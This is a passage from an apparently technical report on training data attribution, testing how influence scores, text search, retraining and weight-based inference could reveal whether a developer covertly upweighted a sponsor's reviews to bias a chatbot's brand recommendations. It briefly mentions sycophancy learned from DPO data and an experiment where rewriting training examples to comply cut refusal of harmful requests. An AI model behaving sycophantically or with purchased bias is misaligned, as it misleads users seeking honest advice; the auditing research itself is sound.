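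TrackStar and TRAK, both described earlier, gained less. TrackStar still averaged only 0.13 with decoys. TRAK compresses the whole document's gradient at once, so it has no separate token scores to choose from. At its usual size, it stayed at 0.07 with 50 documents per fact.

The repair would help an investigator find text that the model had learned too well for ordinary scores to detect. It would not reveal the multiplier, because a log-odds score still measures the effect per copy. The investigator would also have to guess how many tokens to keep. Yu and colleagues found that the best number varied between tasks, and they could compare settings because they knew the right documents.

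### Documents that state a fact without causing the answer

All these recall figures depend on the assumption that the right documents are the ones that state the fact. Yu and colleagues also tested whether a model's answers depend on such documents, using an older dataset of 1.56 million short training examples with labels marking those that state each fact. The labels marked 11,522 examples for 50 facts that a 300-million-parameter model had learned. Yu and colleagues removed different sets of 11,522 examples, trained new models without them, and measured how far accuracy on the 50 facts fell from an average of 86%.

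| How they chose the examples to remove | Share of the labelled examples removed | Fall in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|
| All labelled examples | 100% | 9 |
| BM25 | 76% | 15 |
| TRAK, original | 13% | 8 |
| TRAK, log-odds | 24% | 40 |
| EK-FAC, original | 17% | 30 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds and top ten tokens | 28% | 46 |

Removing every example labelled as stating the facts did surprisingly little damage. Removing the examples EK-FAC selected did five times as much, even though nearly three-quarters of the labelled examples stayed in the corpus. BM25 has much higher recall of the labelled examples than EK-FAC, but it is much worse at finding the examples the model depends on.

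This is partly because some high-ranking examples teach a general pattern, such as what kind of answer a question about birthplaces should have. Removing the examples EK-FAC selected also lowered performance on other facts of the same kinds by about 14 points, but hardly lowered it on unrelated facts.

A method might rightly rank general articles about choosing running shoes above the Tarrow reviews. This is another reason to ask about the difference between Tarrow and Brooks instead of Tarrow alone.

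### Pretraining with and without a property

CATT fine-tunes a finished model on a few thousand documents at most. This training cost the three CATT models that Yu and colleagues checked between 16 and 30 points on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) instead pretrained small models, with up to 356 million parameters, but on as many as 5.6 billion tokens of ordinary text.

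The group chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, and removed the sentences containing it. They trained one model on the full corpus and another on what was left. If the full model got a test item right and the filtered model got it wrong, the full model had presumably learned the answer from the removed sentences. They then ranked a sample of about 5 million sentences by influence on that item and counted how many of the top ten contained the property.

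They ranked sentences by their influence on the correct version of an item minus their influence on an incorrect version. This is the same idea as subtracting Brooks's log-probability from Tarrow's.

Attribution did best on sentences such as "There are few cars", as opposed to the ungrammatical "There are all cars", with up to 86% of the top ten results having the right pattern. Precision reached about 50% for two other patterns, one involving questions and the other words such as "anymore". For reflexive pronouns, as in "the boy hurt himself", it reached only 30% with the largest corpus.

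Attribution did worse on facts than on most of the grammar. When the model had trained on a general corpus, at most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France. When it had trained on Wikipedia, at most 26% did. Both figures are far above chance, since sentences about any one fact make up a tiny part of the 5 million. But the scoring was lenient, because a sentence counted as a hit if it mentioned both names, even if it didn't state the fact.

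The problem seems to persist in larger models. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Ruis and colleagues on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, where documents supporting a fact appeared in the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

The choice of test facts also favours the attribution methods. The Wikipedia model knew 659 of the facts that its corpus supported. Sindlinger and colleagues then removed the sentences that mention both halves of each fact, and many that mention only one, and trained a new model, which still knew 398 of them. They tested attribution mainly on the 261 facts the new model didn't know, for which the removed sentences had clearly mattered. Some of the 398 may have survived because the filter missed unusual spellings, but the model probably learned others from indirect evidence, in which case there is no single group of right documents to find.

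### What the top ten would look like for a brand

Sindlinger and colleagues also looked at what the methods returned instead. With K-FAC on the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences for a fact named only one of its two entities, and 19% named both. Between 4% and 9% had the right relation but the wrong answer, such as a sentence about Germany's capital for a question about France's.

At those rates, about two of the ten highest-ranked sentences for Tarrow would mention both Tarrow and running shoes. Six or seven would mention only one of them, such as a sentence from a store directory that lists Tarrow or from an article on when to replace running shoes. There might also be a sentence recommending Brooks. Nothing in such a list would suggest that anyone had bought influence, and even the sentences that mention both could be unfavourable, such as "Tarrow recalls 4,000 running shoes".

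The store directory may be a real cause of the recommendation rather than an error, because every mention of Tarrow makes the name a little more likely whenever the model has to name a brand. Sindlinger and colleagues think this partly explains their result, since mentions of a single entity are far more common than sentences that mention both entities. An investigator would have to accept that ordinary mentions of a brand can legitimately rank above the text its owner paid for.

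Other hits come from the way the method scales its scores. About 22% of the top sentences for facts were fragments with no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues scaled every gradient to the same length, as TrackStar does, and suspect that this gives too much weight to a name in a very short text. Datelines from Tarrow's press releases could fill the top of a ranking for the same reason.

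Using the contrast worked much better than ranking by the correct sentence alone for reflexive pronouns and words such as "anymore". It made little difference for facts. Subtracting one brand from another is still sensible, but these results don't show that it would remove the irrelevant mentions.

### Attribution against a plain text search

BM25, the text search in both studies, needs no model. It scores each document by the words it shares with the question, giving rare words more weight and adjusting for the document's length. In CATT, it found every real document in the version without decoys, and 89% with decoys and 50 documents per fact. It ran in seconds on an ordinary processor, while the job that computed EK-FAC and two simpler scores for 5,000 documents took about 39 hours on an A100 graphics chip.

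BM25 did less well in the pretraining study. It was perfect for reflexive pronouns, where the test sentences differ in a word such as "himself", and it equalled the best attribution method for the question pattern, but it did worse than the best method on the other two patterns and on facts. Its weaker result on facts was partly due to the contrast. When two sentences differ only in "France" and "Germany", subtracting their scores removes every other word from the search, so BM25 returns any sentence that mentions France. It improved substantially when Sindlinger and colleagues searched with the correct sentence alone.

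The studies' results conflict less than they seem to. BM25 performs best when a question and its source share a rare word, and every CATT function shares one with its documents. "Tarrow" is also a rare word, so an investigator who had the training corpus could find the 5,000 reviews with a text search in minutes, and attribution would add little. Attribution would add more for a famous brand, where the investigator needs to know which of millions of mentions matter. Text search would also help little with preferences like those in Olmo's DPO data, which hardly mentions the brands.

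A text search also cannot show that a model learned anything from the documents it finds. BM25 would return the same Tarrow reviews for a chatbot that was trained on them and for one that wasn't. Attribution scores depend on the model's weights, so in principle they can differ between the two chatbots.

The remaining test is designed to make text search fail. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) continued the pretraining of nine open models, with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters, on FakeWiki, a collection of 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles along with paraphrases and "anti-documents". An anti-document keeps an article's subject, style and much of its wording, but removes or changes the facts needed to answer the test questions. For Tarrow, an anti-document would be a review with the same shoe, course and phrases, but without the verdict.

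Li and colleagues counted a success when the source article, or a valid variant of it, appeared in the top ten results. The best of eleven text-search methods succeeded 37.3% of the time, averaged over all models and question styles. A scorer they trained for the task, using the models' internal activity as well as text, reached 52.2%. Those rates fell to 12.0% and 17.7% when the question approached its subject indirectly. This is discouraging for the Tarrow case, because people who ask a chatbot for running shoes rarely mention the brand.

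The eleven methods did not include BM25 or influence functions, so the figures can't settle which approach is better. The trained scorer would also be hard to use on a commercial chatbot. It learned from answers to questions about 80% of the articles, with the source of each answer supplied, and an outside investigator has no such answers for a real model. A developer could produce them by adding invented articles to its training data. Even then, a high rank is evidence that a document supports an answer, not proof that it caused the answer, as Li and colleagues warn.

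### How close these tests come to a preference

None of the three studies measured a preference. They used facts and grammar because researchers can identify the documents that contain them. Sindlinger and colleagues required a property that a filter can isolate and that appears in particular examples. A preference for Brooks that emerges from thousands of answers about kettles and taxes meets neither condition, so these tests exclude the hardest cases by design.

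They also leave out the multiplier. CATT varies the wording, and Sindlinger and colleagues removed repeated sentences from their general corpus before training, which cut it by about half. They then trained each model on its corpus for one pass.

CATT's second task is probably the closest to a choice between two familiar brands. Each fact is a rule that sends one kind of object to one of two queues, Cedar or Birch, depending on a single property. For example, a suitcase might go to Birch if it has a red strap and to Cedar otherwise. Both answers appear in every training document, much as Tarrow and Brooks might both appear in many shoe reviews, so the answer's name alone doesn't identify the source. The test questions use new nouns and new combinations of properties.

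BM25 still scored 1.00, because each rule has its own vocabulary of straps, locks and so on. Every gradient method did much worse. EK-FAC's recall averaged 0.19 in its original form and 0.55 with log-odds and top-token scoring, and no other method averaged more than 0.35 even after the changes. The modified EK-FAC found 87% of the documents when each rule had five, but only 41% when each had 50, from a pool of 2,500. By comparison, the Tarrow reviews are 5,000 documents among 100 million.

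## Retraining a model without the suspect data

Yu and colleagues identified the examples a model depended on by removing them and retraining it. An investigator could do the same with the Tarrow chatbot by training a second version that counts the reviews once and asking both versions about running shoes. This counterfactual retraining is the most direct test of cause because it produces the missing baseline instead of estimating it. It requires no Hessian and no assumption that training reached a minimum.

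Retraining can only test documents that someone already suspects, so a text search or an attribution method has to come first.

### Designing the test for a brand

The second version should give the reviews their ordinary weight rather than delete them. Deleting them would also remove any preference for Tarrow that the model would have learned from counting the 5,000 favourable reviews once, so the deal would look more effective than it was. If the developer counted every shoe review from the same site twice, the ordinary weight is two.

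Everything else should stay the same, including the other documents, their order, the learning rate and the number of training steps. Removing 45,000 extra copies from the corpus would push later documents into different batches. Leaving each extra copy in place and multiplying its loss by zero avoids this. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) removed examples from their test models this way in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*.

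Post-training makes it harder to define what should stay the same when the model is retrained. An earlier version of the chatbot, which already favoured Tarrow, may have written some of the answers in the DPO pairs. If the investigator reuses those pairs, they may carry part of the purchased preference into the retrained model, and the test would then understate the deal's effect. If the retrained model writes new answers, the test covers the whole effect but changes a lot of other data. Running the test both ways would show how much of the preference passed through the pairs.

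The investigator also needs a control, because removing any 9 million tokens might change the chatbot's answers about shoes a little. The control runs would remove random groups of documents with the same total length, some from the whole corpus and some from reviews of other shoes. If removing these groups changed the Tarrow score almost as much as removing the suspect copies did, the suspect copies would have no special effect on the score.

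Finally, the investigator should choose the questions and the score before training anything. Otherwise they could easily find some phrasing for which the two versions differ.

### Variation between training runs

Training is partly random. A number called the seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of its data, so two runs on identical text with different seeds give different models. One may describe Tarrow more favorably than the other does, for reasons unrelated to the reviews.

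*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats each training run as a draw from a distribution of possible models. On this view, removing data changes the distribution, and the investigator has to detect that change from a few draws. Earlier researchers had found that attribution methods poorly predict the effect of removing a single example. Mlodozeniec and colleagues call such tests "not broken, just noisy", because removing one example changes the distribution so little that detecting the change would take many runs.

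A purchase should be easier to detect, but probably not from a single pair of runs. Suppose the deal raises the log-probability of recommending Tarrow by 0.26, and this log-probability has a standard deviation of 0.20 between seeds. The difference between one run with the extra weight and one without it then has a standard deviation of 0.28, which is larger than the effect. With ten runs of each kind, the standard deviation of the difference in averages falls to 0.09, and the effect would be detectable. The 0.20 is invented, and nobody seems to have published a real figure for brand preferences in a large model.

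Researchers who retrain language models usually manage fewer runs than that. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compared ways of choosing pretraining text, using 12 combinations of method, source and scale. It trained a model from scratch on each with three seeds, 36 runs in all, and kept the selected text fixed across seeds so that any spread came from the training itself. It still treats its three-seed averages as descriptive, not as a formal test.

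Comparing averages across training runs can also miss an effect. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found one training point whose removal barely moved the average prediction but made the predictions vary far more from run to run. Similarly, giving Tarrow's reviews extra weight might make every run favour Tarrow slightly, when otherwise some runs would favour it strongly and others would favour Brooks. The average could stay the same, but the sponsor would still benefit, because the developer usually releases only one run and that run would now favour Tarrow.

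*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) separates the question of how a newly trained model would behave, on average, if the data were different from the question of how this particular model would have behaved. Repeating the test over many seeds answers the first question. Answering the second for the chatbot requires retraining it with its original seed and data order, so that only the weight of the reviews changes.

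An accusation concerns a particular chatbot, so the tests should include its original seed, along with others. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that many standard training routines are not smooth, meaning that a tiny change in the data's weight can change the result erratically. A single matched pair might therefore differ because of this instability rather than the reviews.

### Why scores for single documents don't add up

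Adding up the influence scores of the 45,000 extra copies would take less compute than retraining a large model this many times, but a toy example shows that the total can be badly wrong.

Suppose a model is trained on ten documents about brand A and ten about brand B, and its chance of picking A equals A's share of the exposures, where each time a document is sampled counts as one exposure. If every document is sampled once, the chance is 10/20, or 0.50. If the developer samples each of A's documents three times, the chance rises to 30/40, or 0.75.

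Removing one exposure from the finished model's training lowers the chance by about 0.006. At that rate, removing all 20 extra exposures would lower it by 0.125. The true fall is 0.25, twice as much.

The score for a single exposure is accurate, but it underestimates the effect of each of the next 19 removals. As A's exposures disappear, each remaining one makes up more of the total, so the last of the 20 removals lowers the chance by 0.024, about four times as much as the first.

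The error grows with the multiplier:

| Times each A document counts | Chance of picking A | Predicted fall | True fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.49 |

With Tarrow's multiplier of ten, the added scores would account for less than a fifth of the effect. Beyond a multiplier of three, the predicted fall shrinks as the true fall grows, so an investigator who relied on it would find the largest purchases the least suspicious. Starting from a model trained without the extra weight overestimates the effect instead. Its slope of 0.025 per exposure predicts that 20 more exposures would raise the chance by 0.50, when the true rise is 0.25.

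The brand preference in Graf's largest base model levelled off in a similar way, although real models do not pick brands by counting documents. A slope measured at the highest dose would be close to zero.

In the toy example with a multiplier of three, deleting the documents altogether lowers the chance from 0.75 to zero, which is three times the effect of the extra sampling. An investigator who deleted the reviews and attributed the whole change to the deal would therefore overstate the deal's effect, while one who added up individual scores would understate it.

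The investigator could get a better estimate by measuring the slope at several intermediate weights and adding up the pieces. But measuring each slope requires training a model at that weight, and once the investigator has those models, they can compare them directly.

### Testing predictions against retrained models

Researchers who want to know how well an attribution method predicts retraining usually report the linear datamodeling score. To compute it, they

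1. choose many random groups of training examples, each perhaps 1% of the data;
2. train a new model without each group and record how some output changes, such as the loss on one test question;
3. predict each change by adding up the method's scores for the examples in the group;
4. rank the groups by predicted change and by actual change, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

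A score of 1 means the method ranked the groups correctly, and 0 means its ranking was no better than chance. The score seems fairly stable. *dattri* (2024), which describes a software library for attribution, reports small error bars over five seeds on two image classifiers, except for methods that scored close to zero.

For Tarrow, the score has two weaknesses. It measures only the order of the changes, not their size, so a method whose predictions were all ten times too small could still score 1. Also, a random 1% of the corpus would contain only about 50 of the 5,000 reviews. A method can predict the effects of such small, scattered removals almost perfectly and still fail when the investigator reduces the weight of all the reviews together, as in the toy example.

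### Following the training run

Ordinary influence functions use only the finished model. Other methods estimate a document's effect by tracing it through the sequence of updates, starting when the model was trained on it. These methods account for the order of the data and for training that stopped before reaching a minimum. An exact calculation requires the state of the model at every step.

Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, reduced the number of saved copies to six. Their method, SOURCE, divides the run into a few segments, normally three, and treats the gradients and the curvature as constant within each. Consider one direction in which the weights can move, with curvature h, during a segment of K steps at learning rate η. In the basic version of the method, two quantities matter:

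response = (1 − e^(−ηKh)) / h

survival = e^(−ηKh)

The response is how far the model's weights move in a given direction when a document in a training segment counts slightly more in training. The survival is the share of an earlier movement that remains after a segment. SOURCE calculates a document's effect on the finished model by multiplying the document's response by the survival for every later segment.

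Suppose ηK is 100. In a steep direction, with h = 1, the response is about 1 and almost none of the effect from earlier segments survives. In a flat direction, with h = 0.001, the response is about 95 and about 90% of that effect survives. The ordinary influence formula gives a response of 1/h, or 1,000, in the flat direction because it assumes that training ran until it converged. SOURCE therefore limits the response without a hand-chosen damping value.

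An investigator also needs the survival factor to trace an assistant's preference back to pretraining. Most of a preference for Tarrow will survive SFT if the SFT data hardly constrains what the model says about shoe brands, because the SFT loss is then flat in that direction. Many SFT examples comparing brands will make the loss steep and remove most of the preference.

Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE on image classifiers trained on one set of pictures and then another, to see how well it predicted the effect of removing pictures from the first set. It predicted the changes better than influence functions and TRAK, which had to treat both stages as one. It also did better on most of their single-stage tasks. But their largest model had only 120 million parameters, and they did not try pretraining followed by SFT. With six saved copies of the model, SOURCE takes about six times as much compute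 as influence functions, and a lighter version takes three times as much.

MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's method, works backwards from the finished model's answer through every training step, without approximating training as a series of constant segments. It calculates the exact slope for every training example at once, which is the rate at which the answer would have changed with a slight change in that example's weight.

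When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the data, MAGIC scored 0.97 on a fine-tuned language model with 2 billion parameters, while EK-FAC and TRAK did no better than guessing. On a small image classifier, MAGIC scored 0.96 and the existing methods scored about 0.25. MAGIC's accuracy fell when they removed up to 20% of the data, because it calculates the slope exactly but still assumes that the effect of removing data follows a straight line. In the toy example, MAGIC would return the figure of about 0.006 per exposure and predict the same wrong fall of 0.125.

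Removing more data does not always make predictions less accurate. Chen and colleagues compared MAGIC's predictions with 300 retrained models at each size of removal. For a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on 2,048 short passages, the predictions scored above 0.99 whether they removed 1% or 5% of the data. For an image classifier, the score fell from 0.91 at 1% to 0.78 at 5%.

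One backward pass takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, and every question needs its own pass. Chen and colleagues tried to reduce the compute by combining 500 questions into 50 passes, but the best score on the language model then fell to 0.39. The need for separate passes would hardly matter for Tarrow, because a single pass can measure any fixed combination of questions. The investigator could average the difference between Tarrow and Brooks over hundreds of phrasings and run one pass for the average.

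MAGIC costs more than retraining once without the extra weight. It makes sense when nobody knows which documents to suspect, because it scores all of them. An investigator who already suspects the 5,000 reviews would learn more by spending the same money on retraining three to five models.

Methods of this kind can also go wrong over long runs. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, traced the errors of one widely used family to three sources:

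- **A mismatch with the real training procedure.** Most of these methods assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight and carries momentum from earlier steps. When Deng and colleagues accounted for AdamW, the correlation between predicted and true effects rose from 0.48 to 0.84 for GPT-2 and from 0.33 to 0.67 for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, at the learning rates where each did best.
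- **The use of slopes.** The error from treating each step as a straight line grows with the learning rate and with the number of steps that follow. At the highest learning rate they tried on the Llama model, the correlation was only 0.28 even after the correction.
- **The hardware.** Rounding and small differences between runs on graphics chips add a little error that no method can remove.

For each test, Deng and colleagues removed one example from one training step, a much smaller change than Tarrow's. The Llama run also lasted only 64 steps. A pretraining run can last hundreds of thousands, so these results give little reason to trust scores for reviews used early in pretraining.

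### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting the same examples

If influence scores find the examples behind a behaviour, changing how much those examples count in training should change the behaviour. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues tested this in September 2026 on four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They looked at whether the models declined to answer questions that have no reliable answer.

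They scored 64,000 SFT examples with EK-FAC and selected the 1,600 predicted to encourage declining most and the 1,600 predicted to discourage it most. They then deleted the selected examples, doubled their weight, or kept the questions and rewrote the answers, and retrained each model from the same starting point with the same data order. They did the same with random groups of the same size.

Deleting or doubling examples had weak and unstable effects, often no larger than for random groups and sometimes in the wrong direction. Other weights showed no consistent relationship between weight and effect. Rewriting examples worked much better. The largest model originally declined 47% of the unanswerable questions. It declined 63% after the researchers substituted refusals for the answers that discouraged declining, and 50% after they rewrote random examples.

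A second experiment, on refusing harmful requests, gave a similar result. On one safety test, deleting the examples that supposedly did the most to encourage refusal lowered the score by 1.6 points, while deleting random examples lowered it by 3.5. Rewriting the same examples so that they complied with the requests lowered the score by 42.5 points, compared with 21 for rewriting random examples.

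This complicates any investigation of Tarrow, because the deal changed the weight given to reviews. The developer could still be guilty if the preference remains after an investigator deletes the top-ranked documents. The ranking may have been wrong, or the remaining data may produce the same behavior, as seems to have happened with sycophancy in Olmo's DPO data. The proper test is to change the weight of the reviews the developer is suspected of multiplying, whatever their rank.

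Rewriting the suspect reviews instead of removing them would give a more dramatic result, but it would not show whether the original reviews had affected the chatbot. If the investigator rewrote 5,000 Tarrow reviews to praise Brooks, the retrained chatbot would probably favour Brooks more even if the originals had never affected it, because the rewritten text has an effect of its own.

Reweighting may work better on a purchased multiplier than it did on Luo's examples. Declining to answer is a broad habit that many SFT examples can teach, and doubling an example's weight is a mild change compared with counting text ten times. If the suspect data is a few thousand repeated reviews of one obscure brand, there is less other text that could teach the model the same thing.

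### The cost of retraining each stage

The computation needed for retraining depends mainly on the stage at which the suspect data entered. Training a given model takes roughly the same computation per token, so stages can be compared by their token counts. At 512 tokens per answer, Olmo 3's DPO data contains about 270 million tokens, while Llama 3.1's pretraining used about 15 trillion. For a model of the same size, repeating pretraining on that scale would take tens of thousands of times as much computation as repeating DPO. Reinforcement learning falls in between, because the model has to generate many answers during training.

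An investigator with enough access could therefore run the full design, with ten seeds and several control groups, to test for a purchase in SFT or DPO data. Every run would start from the same pretrained model. Luo's experiments, which involved retraining models of up to 7 billion parameters many times on eight H200 chips, show that this is practical.

Influence bought in pretraining is much harder to test. The developer's own model supplies only one run in which the suspect data had extra weight, so comparing three seeds with that weight and three without it requires at least five more pretraining runs. Each run must also be followed by post-training, which can remove much of a preference. A developer is unlikely to repeat a frontier pretraining run five times to settle a dispute about a product preference.

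Retraining would cost less if the developer had added the reviews late in pretraining. The investigator could then start from a checkpoint saved just before the reviews appeared and repeat only the rest of pretraining without them. If the reviews were spread over the whole corpus, the investigator would have to retrain from the beginning.

It makes sense to begin with post-training. If the preference disappears when the investigator repeats SFT and DPO with the suspect examples at ordinary weight, the investigator does not need to repeat pretraining. If it remains, the cause may lie in the pretrained model or in post-training data that nobody suspected.

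### Small models as stand-ins

When the real model is too expensive to retrain, the investigator can train smaller models on the same kind of data, with and without the extra weight. Graf's largest model took nine hours to pretrain. At that rate, 30 runs would take about eleven days on the same machines, which would allow ten seeds with the extra weight, ten without it and ten with a random control.

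Small models can also help choose which data to test. Luo and colleagues ranked the SFT data with their 1-billion-parameter Olmo model, then trained the other three models with the selected examples rewritten. This generally still had a much larger effect than rewriting random examples. The rankings from the smaller and larger Olmo models also shared 41.5% of the 1,600 examples that most encouraged declining, and 49.5% of those that most discouraged it.

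Models from different families agreed less. About 15% of the examples estimated to discourage declining most in Google's Gemma 3 were among those estimated to encourage it most in the small Olmo model. A stand-in from another developer could therefore misjudge whether some documents encourage or discourage a behavior. These tests also used rewriting, so they do not show that a small model can predict the effect of changing a document's weight in a large one.

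Using a small model as a stand-in for a larger one can understate or overstate the data's effect. Graf's lowest dose moved the smallest base model much less than the largest, so the small model would have understated the effect. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept more of its preference after SFT, so using it in place of the finished assistant would have overstated the effect.

The investigator also has to decide how many reviews to include in the stand-in's corpus. That corpus might be a thousandth the size of the original, in which case keeping the reviews at the same share would leave five of them, and keeping all 5,000 would make their share a thousand times larger. Graf's results suggest that in base models the number of tokens matters more than the share, but they cover only a twentyfold range of model sizes. The investigator could reasonably try both options at several model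 sizes and see whether the effect of the multiplier grows, shrinks or stays level as the models get larger.

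## What can be inferred from the weights or the API alone

Retraining even a small stand-in model requires the suspect reviews and a corpus to put them in. Most outsiders have no access to the developer's corpus. They can query the Tarrow chatbot through its API, the interface that lets other companies' software use the model. If the developer has published the weights, outsiders can also run the model themselves and compute its gradients.

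Training data attribution in the strict sense isn't possible with the weights or the API alone, because it ranks training documents and the auditor has no list of them. An auditor with the weights could collect Tarrow reviews from the web and compute their influence scores. But the formula scores any text, whether or not the model trained on it, so a review written after training might score as high as one that the developer counted ten times during training.

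Researchers have therefore tried to work backwards from a model to broader facts about its data, such as the data mixture. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) defines a data mixture as the probabilities of drawing training samples from each domain, such as code or Wikipedia. Recovering the mixture would help with Tarrow because it includes the multiplier, which influence scores leave out, but it is difficult to recover in enough detail.

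### Estimating the mixture from generated text

The least demanding method, published in May 2026, needs only text that the model writes. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *LLMSurgeon*, assume that a model given neutral prompts produces each kind of text about as often as it met that kind in training. They then

1. train a classifier on 5,000 known documents from each domain, and measure how often it confuses one domain with another;
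2. generate many texts with the target model and classify them;
3. find the mixture that would produce those results, given the classifier's known mistakes.

Suppose the classifier recognizes 90% of books but also labels 20% of web pages as books. If it labels 34% of the model's output as books, the corrected share is 20%, because 0.9 × 20% + 0.2 × 80% = 34%. With many domains, the method looks for the shares π, all at least zero and adding up to one, that minimize

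‖Cᵀπ − p‖²

where p holds the shares that the classifier reported and C records its mistakes.

Luo, Cui and colleagues tested this on open models with published mixtures. Their score, overlap accuracy, is 100% minus the share of the mixture that the estimate puts in the wrong domain. With six broad domains, it was 94% to 95% for three models and 79% for a fourth. With 17 domains it fell to between 62% and 66%, and with 87 programming languages, the finest categories they tried, it was 30%. Some individual estimates show how the method fails:

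| Model | Category | True share | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Web pages | 81.1% | 84.0% |
| OLMo-1B | Code | 13.4% | 12.9% |
| OLMo-1B | Scientific papers | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| StarCoder | Java | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| StarCoder | JavaScript | 9.7% | 0.0% |
| StarCoder | Python | 9.1% | 27.0% |

The method also could not distinguish Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, from C4, a filtered version of it. When Luo, Cui and colleagues treated the two as different domains, its accuracy for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model dropped from 95% to 42%.

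In their test most relevant to Tarrow, they trained small GPT-2 models on corpora in which 5%, 10% or 20% of the tokens were planted toxic text, and estimated those shares at 7.9%, 12.0% and 22.7%. Errors of two to three points are impressive for a method that uses only the model's output. But in a trillion-token corpus, Tarrow's reviews make up only 0.001% of the tokens, even when the developer counts them ten times, so the errors are two to three thousand times larger than the share to be measured. Luo, Cui and colleagues also warn that extensive post-training can distort the estimate, and any commercial chatbot has been extensively post-trained.

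### One brand's share of its category

The multiplier is much easier to see within a product category. Suppose the corpus contains 250,000 shoe reviews, and 5,000 of them, or 2%, are Tarrow's. Counting each of Tarrow's reviews ten times raises its share to 50,000 out of 295,000, or 17%. If an auditor could estimate this share to within a few percentage points and knew that Tarrow had about 2% of the shoe reviews on the public web, they would have real evidence that Tarrow's reviews were given extra weight.

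The closest experiment tried to infer the proportion of women among the patients in a model's training data. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters on conversations between patients and doctors, with women making up 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients. They prompted each model with openings such as a patient greeting the doctor, generated 2,000 continuations per prompt, and counted how many of the invented patients were women.

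When the models had trained on whole conversations, the average error was between 0.6 and 5.6 points. When they had trained only to produce the doctor's replies, as in ordinary SFT, it was between 1.5 and 47 points. The patient's sex usually appears in the question, so these models had learned less about it, and the share of women in their output seems to have drifted towards its level before fine-tuning, 63% to 68%. Asking the models directly for the percentage gave errors of 4 to 23 points.

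A brand recommendation appears in the assistant's reply, so it is more like the medical conditions that Huang, Yadav and colleagues also tested, which both patient and doctor discuss. When models were trained only on the replies, the estimated shares were off by 1.4 to 3.9 percentage points for mental and digestive disorders, and by about 8 points for childbirth, which had a true share of 10.6%.

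Most of these errors are small enough that the estimates could distinguish 2% from 17%. But the models had just been fine-tuned on a single medical dataset, so what they wrote about patients came largely from that dataset. A chatbot's answers about running shoes draw on reviews, shop pages and forum posts, and then on post-training. Parikh found that post-training can shift brand preferences even when its data hardly mentions the brands. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026) argues that alignment training makes this kind of inference about training data harder.

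For brands, the method is also nearly circular. An auditor who generates a thousand shoe recommendations and counts those for Tarrow has measured the chatbot's preference for Tarrow again. The auditor can infer the share of Tarrow reviews in the training data from this count only if nothing else affects the preference, and whether anything else does is what the auditor was trying to find out.

A second method from Huang, Yadav and colleagues partly avoids this. They trained several dozen "shadow" models on similar data with known shares of women, and learned which word frequencies went with which shares. For models trained only on replies, this reduced the largest errors to about 22 points, and most errors were between 7 and 11. The method requires knowing how the developer fine-tuned the model and on how many examples. When the shadow models came from a different base model than the target,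 the errors at the 30% and 70% shares rose from about 7 points to 20.

### Comparing the weights before and after fine-tuning

Some developers publish both a pretrained model and the assistant they made from it. Subtracting the pretrained model's weights from the assistant's gives the total change from post-training. This difference can help detect only purchased influence that was added in post-training, because text upweighted in pretraining has already affected both models.

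The method called WARP, which Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) describe in *WARP*, uses this difference to estimate how the fine-tuning data was divided among known categories. The auditor needs both sets of weights and labelled examples from the same source as the fine-tuning data. Because the real steps between the two models are missing, WARP makes up substitutes by blending the weights:

θₜ = (1 − αₜ) θ_base + αₜ θ_final

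As αₜ goes from near 0 to near 1, in 15 steps, the blend moves from the pretrained model to the finished one. At each step WARP scores every labelled example z:

score = −∇L(z, θₜ) · (θ_final − θₜ) / ‖θ_final − θₜ‖

Each score measures how far training on an example z would push the model in the direction it actually went. If examples from one category consistently push that way, the developer probably used many of them. WARP averages the scores by category and converts the averages into shares of the training data, using either a fixed formula or a small network trained on models whose data mixtures are known.

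Huang, Goyal and colleagues tested WARP in July 2026 on two small, old models, with 3 to 10 categories per dataset. The average error in a category's share was 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for the smallest GPT-2, compared with 15.4 from assuming that every category had an equal share. With ten categories, WARP's best error on GPT-2 was 6.3 points, hardly better than the 6.9 from assuming equal shares.

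The finest categories in these tests were probably the five levels of sentiment in Yelp reviews, which resemble favourable and unfavourable reviews of the same shoe. WARP's error there was 2.2 points on BERT but about 13 on GPT-2. These datasets contained only the categories being measured. If a developer added 300 recommendations of Tarrow to a post-training set of 260,000 examples, they would make up about 0.1% of it, far below even the smallest of these errors. An auditor could limit the comparison to examples about Tarrow and other shoe brands, but nobody has tested WARP on a small category inside a large mixed dataset. Huang, Goyal and colleagues leave its use on large language models to future work.

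Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, look for actual documents instead of shares. They also start from the pretrained and finished weights, and search a large collection of public text. For each document, they compute how one training step on it would change the pretrained model's last layer, then compress the result. They add documents to a set one at a time so that the combined steps point from the pretrained weights towards the finished ones.

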